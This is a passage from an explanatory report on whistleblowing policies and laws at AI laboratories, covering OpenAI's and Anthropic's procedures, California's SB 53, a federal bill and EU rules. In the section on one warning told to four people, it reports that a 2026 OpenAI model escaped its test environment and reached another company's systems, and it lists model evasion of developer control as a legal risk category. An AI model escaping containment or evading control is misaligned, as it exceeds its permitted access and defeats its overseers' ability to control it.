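| Feedback | For misconduct, an update within 30 days. For safety, notice that the review has ended | Prompt investigation, with no deadline in the framework | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, outcome within 90 | No deadlines |
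| Protection | Retaliation can lead to dismissal | A promise of protection, and no contract terms that stop people raising safety concerns publicly | A ban on named kinds of retaliation, including blacklisting and legal action | No kinds of retaliation named |

Google DeepMind's answers describe the best system of the four, but outsiders can't check them because the company has published only Google's general code of conduct. The company also said that its contract clauses restricted only public disclosure. Those restrictions evidently included the lifelong ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori revealed a year later.

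OpenAI's answers are another reason for caution. The company told the institute that its policy covered credible safety concerns even when no rule had been broken. In the 2024 policy, which was still in force, OpenAI promised to review such concerns but treated them as disagreements about business.

The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored eight companies on features of their policies. Four scored 10 for anonymous reporting with two-way messages, and three scored 0. Only one scored 10 for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, and four scored 0. These scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision, but they suggest that companies find it easier to offer anonymity than a reporting route that bypasses their executives.

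### A skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose a tester at OpenAI learns, a week before a launch, that her team lead has dropped a planned test of the model's ability to attack computer networks. Under the 2026 policy, she first has to work out whether this is misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework or a gap in the launch process as a safety concern. She doesn't know whether the lead deliberately broke a rule or thought the test unnecessary.

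How OpenAI handles a report depends on whether it concerns misconduct or safety. In a misconduct case, investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. They aim to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days. In a safety case, the Compliance team conducts a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, and OpenAI sets no deadline for it. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, but they apply only to misconduct cases.

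OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns through normal business channels first, because judging them takes a lot of context. So the tester asks the lead, who replies that the new model is much like the last one. That may be a good answer, but if it isn't, the concern can stall at this stage until after the launch, because the policy doesn't delay a release while someone considers an objection.

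Her next step is the Integrity Line, a hotline where she can exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify her, but if only five people knew about the test, the lead can probably guess who reported it. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its personnel from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, but the main text of the 2026 policy does not repeat the prohibition. If she takes the test plan home as evidence, she may commit misconduct herself, since OpenAI's examples of theft include removing documents from its computer systems "unless protected by law".

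Compliance then reviews the concern with experts in the subject. AIWI could not tell whether these experts would come from inside or outside the company, and insiders may well be the lead's close colleagues. The tester wants to know whether the model is safe to release without the test, but Compliance only has to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If a vice-president knew that the test was missing and approved the launch anyway, Compliance can conclude that this was a business decision with appropriate involvement and close the case.

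Limiting the review in this way makes sense because compliance officers can't settle every scientific dispute, and a hotline that could stop any launch would give every employee a veto. OpenAI also reminds employees that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. The review will also catch a lead who hid the missing test from superiors, but not executives who knew it was missing and decided badly, the failure that most worried William Saunders.

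Compliance may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a release, but the tester has no stated right to take her concern there, or to appeal if Compliance decides not to refer it. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations. The remaining gaps it listed included the lack of an appeal and of a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

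The tester can report to a public authority at any stage without telling OpenAI. If she reports only internally, she depends on the company's promise not to retaliate, and AIWI warns that such promises may not be legally enforceable where an American employer can dismiss staff at will. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who wanted to punish her could call the punishment performance management. After OpenAI dismissed several people who had raised concerns, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting the industry supervise itself.

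### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy on raising concerns covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Employees can file reports on a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX. According to one employee, the platform can be used from a personal device and issues a random password, so the reporter can return later to answer questions anonymously.

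At Anthropic, reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of implementing the framework. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can instead take a concern to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record its findings. In February 2026 it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

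Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators rejected. This is an advantage over OpenAI's policy, in which AIWI found no commitment to regular reports to the board. If five people report the same problem in a year and executives reject every report, Anthropic's directors will at least see that the problem keeps coming up. When an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may tell the public.

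The main weakness is that the officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the framework, and receives reports that someone has broken it. A tester who reports a skipped test may be writing to the executive who approved the release and who can rule that the framework never required the test. In the first published version, complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The current framework requires at least one recipient to be a director but doesn't require that director to be independent, and the board has included both the president and the chief executive.

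An employee whose concern doesn't involve a breach has fewer options. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for reporting breaches as anonymous.

### When the company changes the rule

An employee can report a breach only if the rule still exists. For example, Anthropic's first framework required it to test its models every three months. In its record of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it once finished three days late. It says that the delay improved the tests, and that it then extended the interval to six months. An employee who reported the delay in September 2024 would have had a case, but by the end of October, finishing a few days after three months no longer broke a rule.

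The extension was probably sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, was far more important. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to stop training or releasing models if it could not. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe.

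The remaining commitments are conditional and concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
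- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its firmest new duties are to publish Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its goals. It does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company as saying that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

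A researcher might find that a new model could help a well-funded team design a novel biological weapon, and that the company's safeguards would stop an amateur but not that team. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, releasing the model would probably have been a breach. The current version includes a recommendation that developers be able to withstand such a team, but it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. The researcher can report a breach if the Risk Report hides the problem. If the report describes the problem honestly and the company releases the model anyway, she can still object, but nobody has to investigate her objection or tell the board about it.

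She would find it just as hard to invoke the conditional pause. To show that Anthropic must delay because it is ahead, she would need clear evidence about models that other companies have not released. Even executives have little such evidence, and they decide whether the evidence is clear enough.

Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it would abandon under pressure was of little use to employees. Employees can also enforce a rule about honest reporting more easily, since they can compare a Risk Report with what they know. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Now they see a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text. The change reduced the number of people who could notice a misleading statement, although Anthropic had a security reason for it.

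OpenAI's wider category of safety concerns avoids part of this problem, because an employee can raise a danger that no rule covers. But that concern then gets a review instead of an investigation. At both companies, the stronger procedure depends on someone having broken a rule the company wrote.

### Accountability for the use of an office

The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola rely less on rules in their account of whistleblowing, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018). They treat reporting as an ordinary part of belonging to an organisation, and reject the common picture of the whistleblower as a hero who acts when everything else has failed.

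Their argument starts from the powers that come with a role. An organisation gives its members these powers for certain purposes, and each member can do her own job properly only if the others use theirs for those purposes. Members therefore owe one another an account of how they use their powers. Someone who uses a power in a way she could not justify to her colleagues by reference to its purpose has failed in that duty, even if she has not yet harmed anyone. A colleague who reports her is asking for the account she already owed, and the organisation has to provide a safe way to ask for it.

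Ceva and Bocchiola's view differs from both theories of whistleblowing in the last section. Richard De George bases the duty to report on preventing serious harm, and Michael Davis bases it on the employee's own part in a wrong. For Ceva and Bocchiola, the tester at OpenAI need not show that the model is dangerous or that her work contributes to the danger. The lead is given the power to choose tests so that the company can learn what a model can do. She can easily justify dropping the test if she did so because an earlier one had already answered the question, but not if she did so because her bonus depended on the launch date, even if the rules allowed her to choose.

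A channel designed this way would accept questions as well as accusations, as Anthropic's informal inquiries do. Whoever receives a question would need the authority to demand an answer from any member of the laboratory, including the chief executive, so their job could not depend on the chief executive. The reply would give reasons, whereas OpenAI promises someone with a safety concern only a notice that the review has ended. The people running the channel also have duties of office, which is a good argument for publishing figures on how they handle reports.

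The theory works less well when an office's purpose is vague. An OpenAI executive who cancelled a test to beat a competitor could sincerely say that winning served the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Stephanie Collins's objection to simply telling people to do their jobs applies here too.

Everyone in a company might use their powers exactly as intended and still carry out a reckless plan. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI as a whole was racing towards something it could not control, and he did not mainly accuse particular colleagues of abusing their positions. An employee with that complaint needs someone who can question the plan itself, which is the board's job.

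### An internal audit team

Jonas Schuett, whose survey of the laboratories' governance came up at the start, proposes an internal audit team that would bring such questions to the board without waiting for an employee to complain. He relies on a model that many large companies use, in which three groups share responsibility for risk. The first is the managers and staff who do the work and control its everyday risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and check the first but answer to management. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

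Internal auditors could discover the skipped test without the tester's help. They would compare the tests required before a launch with the records, ask the lead about the missing one and report the answer to the directors. They would also assess whether the required tests were adequate. If a company had weakened its safety framework, auditors could tell the board that the new version left a serious risk uncontrolled. An employee who reports breaches couldn't raise that problem, because nobody would have broken the framework.

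Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive whistleblowers' reports. Auditors are independent of the executives a report may be about, and they already have the authority to inspect documents. An employee could tell them which records to look at without taking copies home.

Schuett acknowledges that audit slows a company down, that senior management may capture the auditors, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI because few professional auditors could tell a weak test from a strong one. A laboratory would probably have to recruit some auditors from its own research teams, and they might then have to judge their friends' work.

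Anthropic has a partly similar practice. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its framework. The reviewers do not judge whether the results were safe. In-house auditors with the powers Schuett describes could examine that too, and they would work year-round.

### Whether internal reporting works

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from over 900 American listed companies for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). The data came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, even though many reports might seem a sign of trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system, a large but not extreme difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending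 lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

The study does not prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits, since well-managed companies may both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble for other reasons. But it suggests that directors should worry when nobody reports anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that no whistleblowing or retaliation case at Anthropic had become public since the institute's previous assessment that summer. Without figures on how many staff use the channel, outsiders can't tell whether employees had little to report, resolved their concerns internally or did not trust the process.

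The results also apply only partly to AI. Lawsuits and fines are reasonable measures of failure where the law forbids the harm, as with fraud or discrimination, but releasing a dangerous model may be lawful. And the worst outcomes laboratories worry about have never happened, so nobody can check whether internal reports make them less likely.

Employees who publicly expose wrongdoing often suffer professionally. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said that they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities as a result.

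The researchers could study only frauds that became public, so their sample leaves out every case in which a manager listened and quietly fixed the problem. They also found that financial rewards mattered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. A laboratory employee who warns of a lawful but dangerous release recovers no money for the government and so can expect no such reward. Like these employees, though, laboratory staff know things that outside auditors and regulators would struggle to find out.

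AIWI cites two figures that make internal reporting look especially dangerous, but comparing them isn't a reliable way to measure the risk. About 75% of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first raised the matter internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The first figure covers only successful whistleblowers and the second only people who suffered retaliation. If both described the same population, internal reporters would suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of others, since 95/75 is 1.27 and 5/25 is 0.2. Some of the gap also exists because an employer can't punish someone for a secret report to a regulator without knowing who made it.

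*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study by Sanna Ali and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethical problems when product launches came first, and found it hard to express those problems in the numbers that managers used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed for their work. The companies had officially adopted ethical principles, but employees took a personal risk by insisting on them, and this was hardest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

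David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). Their concerns ranged from privacy and advertising to military uses. Some had refused work or left their jobs, but many felt unable to act because they needed the income, depended on their employer for a visa or expected managers to put the business first. The studies used small groups of volunteers, so they can't show how common such experiences are, and they predate most of the policies described here. Still, visas and launch dates matter in AI laboratories too. A well-paid researcher may worry less about rent than many of Widder's participants, but she may have far more unsold equity to lose.

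There seems to be no representative survey of laboratory employees. AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, has interviewed some current and former staff, and reports that many do not know, understand or trust their company's procedures. One felt uncomfortable even asking how they worked, and another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI's interviewees are probably more worried than their colleagues, but subtle retaliation is the kind that an employer can most easily overlook. OpenAI says that it may contact people 30 to 45 days after some misconduct investigations, such as those into harassment or discrimination, to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. It makes no similar offer to people who raise safety concerns.

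## What the law requires of laboratories and protects for employees

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite most of what they promise to employees who raise concerns, but on 1 January 2026 California made some of those promises legal duties. Congress is considering a broader federal law, and in August 2026 the European Union extended its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act. These measures mostly forbid companies to punish employees for telling certain people about a danger, and none requires employees to report one.

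### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model that requires more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and of the two, only OpenAI also exceeded the revenue threshold. More companies have probably joined them since.

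A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about how well it complies. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

These duties help employees because an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. Skipping a test that the framework required used to break only a company rule, but at a large developer it now also breaks state law, so any employee can report it with legal protection. This protection lapses for any promise that the company withdraws from its framework, as Anthropic did with one in February 2026.

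SB 53 also protects employees who warn about dangers that break no law, but only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. LawAI thinks the definition of covered employees could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. The product engineer who would have a duty to speak under Michael Davis's theory probably doesn't qualify. Contractors don't qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it.

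A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

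- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a warning about 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would one about a huge cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a Google researcher's warning about the Pentagon's lawful uses of Gemini.

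The employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter every month and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. For catastrophic risks, the monthly updates go beyond OpenAI's own policy, which provides for notice when a case is closed.

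LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company to work out who she is. If she honestly reports a hunch and the company identifies and dismisses her, she may have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for a temporary order that stops the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to a large developer than a fine from the state's labor commissioner, which can be up to $10,000 per violation, or at most 0.002% of the developer's revenue.

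There are no official figures yet on how many employees have made reports under SB 53. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027.

### Who has to prove what

Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer holds most of the evidence and can usually find another reason for its decision. Suppose a tester reports a danger and loses her job two months later, officially for poor performance. Under SB 53 she has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

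The federal bill takes the same test from an aviation safety law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a commentary with the same name as the bill, proposes adding a rule that California already applies to some complaints. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, courts would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. Under the EU's stronger rule, once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it acted for other reasons, however much time has passed.

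### The federal bill

American federal law protects whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but Congress has passed no such law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as S. 1792 in May 2025. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. It would protect them when they report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain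 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have had protection under nearly the same phrase for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. However, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that the phrase would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's words about a failure to respond appropriately. With them, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could cite almost any response, even a superficial one, in its defence. No other federal whistleblower law uses these words, so courts would need years to settle what they mean.

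An employee could take her report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. If her employer retaliated, she would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. No contract could waive her rights or force her into arbitration, a private hearing that many American employment contracts require instead of a trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

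An employee would have up to six years to go to court, but she would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and the aviation procedure that the bill borrows allows only 90 days for that complaint. If she relied on the six-year period, she could miss the earlier deadline and lose her chance to sue.

The bill has broad support but has not passed. Early on, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026)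 describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills this way before they left to campaign. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

The remaining option was the year-end defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December members of Congress were pressing to add stricter controls on chip exports to it. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive in the final text. If it doesn't, and Grassley's bill does not pass separately, supporters will have to start again in January with a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

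### New York, Illinois and the European Union

General employment laws in New York and Illinois protect workers who warn about dangerous activity even if it is legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends the Illinois approach as an alternative to SB 53's high threshold. To be protected, an Illinois employee must believe in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. New York uses a similar standard and also covers contractors, but employees there must usually try to tell the employer before they go to a public body.

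New York also protects an employee who refuses to take part in the dangerous activity. This protection is closer to the right of moral refusal that Google DeepMind's staff have asked for than anything in SB 53 or the federal bill. When the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers of the most powerful models will have new safety duties, and New York employees will be able to report breaches of those duties as violations of the law. But most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California.

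The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. The Directive protects employees who report breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. It also covers contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and board members, and it protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI regrets that California left families out, because in the Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

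Each member state implements the Directive through its own legislation, so details vary. It does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London because Britain has left the EU. They rely on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers warnings about likely dangers to health and safety.

### One warning, told to four people

Suppose an employee whose job is to contain models during tests believes that a new model will escape its test environment, but nobody has broken any law yet. Her fear is realistic, because in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table shows where the law would protect her if her belief is reasonable.

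| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside researcher | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| California's general law | No | No | No | No |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Yes, if the company has failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
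| New York | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Yes, if a breach of the AI Act is very likely | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it counts as a justified public disclosure | Yes, if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent |

Telling her manager is the most ordinary thing she could do, but California law does not clearly protect her if she does. A model that escapes its test environment has evaded its developer's control, but she also needs reason to think that one escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. If she expects the model to damage only a few companies' servers, SB 53 does not protect her. She would be better protected if the company's framework required a containment check and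 the company had skipped it, because she would then be reporting a breach of the law.

The federal bill might not protect her when she first tells her manager about the flaw. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that there was no failure for her to report. She could avoid this problem if the flaw might also let someone steal the model, since the bill protects reports of security lapses whether or not the company has failed to respond.

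Since 2016, federal law has let a researcher disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. If she suspects only a danger, she should describe it to a regulator without revealing trade secrets. The regulator may still be unable to help. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

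An outside researcher may be best able to tell an employee whether she is right, but none of the American laws protects that conversation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. She could ask whether a certain type of environment usually holds a certain type of model, and might learn that she has nothing to report.

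American law protects a researcher even less if she tells a journalist. Some courts have limited an employer's power to dismiss people for acts that serve the public, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer can rarely predict whether a particular case will qualify. The EU protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to do the same where official channels have failed, would be futile, or would be too slow to address a serious and imminent danger. That would give the signatories of the Right to Warn letter much of what they asked for in their fourth principle. Bullock and Arnold, however, think the bill is right to protect warnings about danger only when employees make them to officials or the company itself, because a law that is too broad could help a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor.

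### What federal preemption would do

Congress can override state protections, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 President Trump directed agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that have them, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

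The effect on employees would depend on the wording. A law that overrode state rules on AI would probably end SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk, along with its anonymous channel. Section 1102.5 applies to every industry and would probably survive, but it would not cover reports of SB 53 breaches, because laboratories would no longer have to comply with that law. The New York and Illinois laws also apply to every industry and should survive, so researchers in California could end up with less protection than those in Illinois.

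Congress could avoid this by passing Grassley's bill at the same time. Employees would gain a broader right to warn, but companies would no longer have to run a channel for their warnings, because the bill imposes no affirmative duties on them. Bullock and Arnold count the absence of such duties as one of the bill's strengths, and it probably explains some of the support from both parties.

### Duties for companies, permission for employees

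In all these laws, the duties to act fall mainly on companies. A California developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An employee who knows about the incident does not have to report it to either.

Most of the incidents on California's list involve harm that has already happened. LawAI points out that a company doesn't have to report a specific and substantial danger before it causes harm. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, but each company writes its own. If a company overlooks or plays down a danger, the state may depend on an employee to report it, though the law doesn't require the employee to do so.

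A researcher's moral position may differ from her legal one. SB 53 makes reporting less risky for covered employees and gives them an official to report to, so some of them may now meet De George's conditions for a duty to blow the whistle. The condition most in doubt is the chance of success, because the official may have no power to act.

### Going further on contracts, testers and shares

Several proposals would protect employees better without forcing anyone to report. One would forbid companies to write contracts that discourage reporting. The federal bill makes such terms unenforceable, but this helps only employees who know that and are willing to be sued. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by Congress's auditors that broad confidentiality agreements deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them.

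They would copy Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes it illegal to impede anyone from reporting to the Commission. An agreement can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. In the 2024 fiscal year the Commission brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, so a federal rule would mostly extend this protection to people SB 53 doesn't cover and to vaguer wording that discourages reports without forbidding them.

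A ban like this would still let companies use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. A company could comply by adding a clear sentence stating that nothing in the contract prevents a report to the authorities. This would be a very small burden, so the case for the ban is strong.

Another proposal, by Gitau and colleagues, would protect anyone who has access to a private system under a written agreement, including people whom the laboratory does not pay. Laboratories rely on outside organisations and academics to test their models, and these testers may see a company leave an alarming result out of its public report. The federal bill does not clearly protect an evaluator who works for another organisation against the laboratory. It probably would not clearly protect an embedded evaluator either, meaning an outside researcher with access close to an employee's.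 Gitau and colleagues point out that Congress and the Supreme Court have already extended other whistleblower laws to the staff of contractors.

A laboratory can punish an unpaid tester only by withdrawing access, and it often has good reasons to withdraw it. If every tester who lost an account could sue, laboratories might invite fewer testers. It seems safer to let testers claim protection only after they have reported a serious danger through an official channel. The company could then defend itself by proving that it would have withdrawn access anyway.

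The third gap is equity, which OpenAI used as leverage against Daniel Kokotajlo. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Assuming half is equity, double back pay for one year would be about $557,000 if a court excluded equity and about $1.1 million if it included equity. Neither sum compensates an engineer for shares she already owns but cannot sell because the company has shut her out of its share sales.

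Courts have not settled whether equity counts as back pay, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. The main argument against including it is that nobody can value a private company's shares precisely. A judge could avoid much of that problem by ordering the company to restore the shares or let the employee take part in the next share sale. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

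### Whether some reports should be compulsory

Other safety-critical industries go further and require individuals to report. In the EU, pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft engineers must report certain safety events within 72 hours, and employers may not punish them for honest mistakes. In American nuclear power, the duty falls on directors and responsible officers. Since 1974, they have had to notify the regulator immediately if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, unless they know the regulator has already been adequately informed. An officer who knowingly fails to do so can be fined personally.

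Compelling employees to report would help most when several of them know about the same danger, because each may hope that a colleague will report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* employees each gain a benefit *b* if anyone reports, and whoever reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If all of them report with the same probability and none could do better by changing it, the chance that nobody reports is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). This chance rises with the number of witnesses. When *c* is half of *b*, it is 25% with two witnesses and about 42% with five.

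A legal duty to report, with a penalty for breaking it, means that staying silent also carries a risk. It also lets an employee tell colleagues who call her disloyal that the law required her to report. But good protection can do a lot without compulsion. If better laws made the personal harm from reporting only a tenth as large as the benefit, the chance that all five stayed silent would be below 6% by the same formula.

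Requiring ordinary employees to report dangers is open to serious objections. AI researchers disagree about which test results are alarming, whereas pilots know what counts as a near miss. It would be unfair to punish a researcher for misjudging a "substantial danger". Frightened staff might report everything, and California's agencies do not yet have the experts to sort the reports. Others might avoid looking closely at a model, or stop writing their worries down, so that nobody could later prove what they knew. The burden would also fall hardest on safety staff, who see the most evidence.

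The nuclear rule avoids most of these problems because it puts the duty on people with power over the company. A law for laboratories could name a few observable events, such as a model getting out of its test environment or crossing a danger threshold in the company's own framework, and make a senior officer personally responsible for reporting them. The engineer who doubted the test environment could still choose whether to go to a regulator, but the officer would have to report the model once it got out, even if it had done no damage.

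## The resignations of 2026

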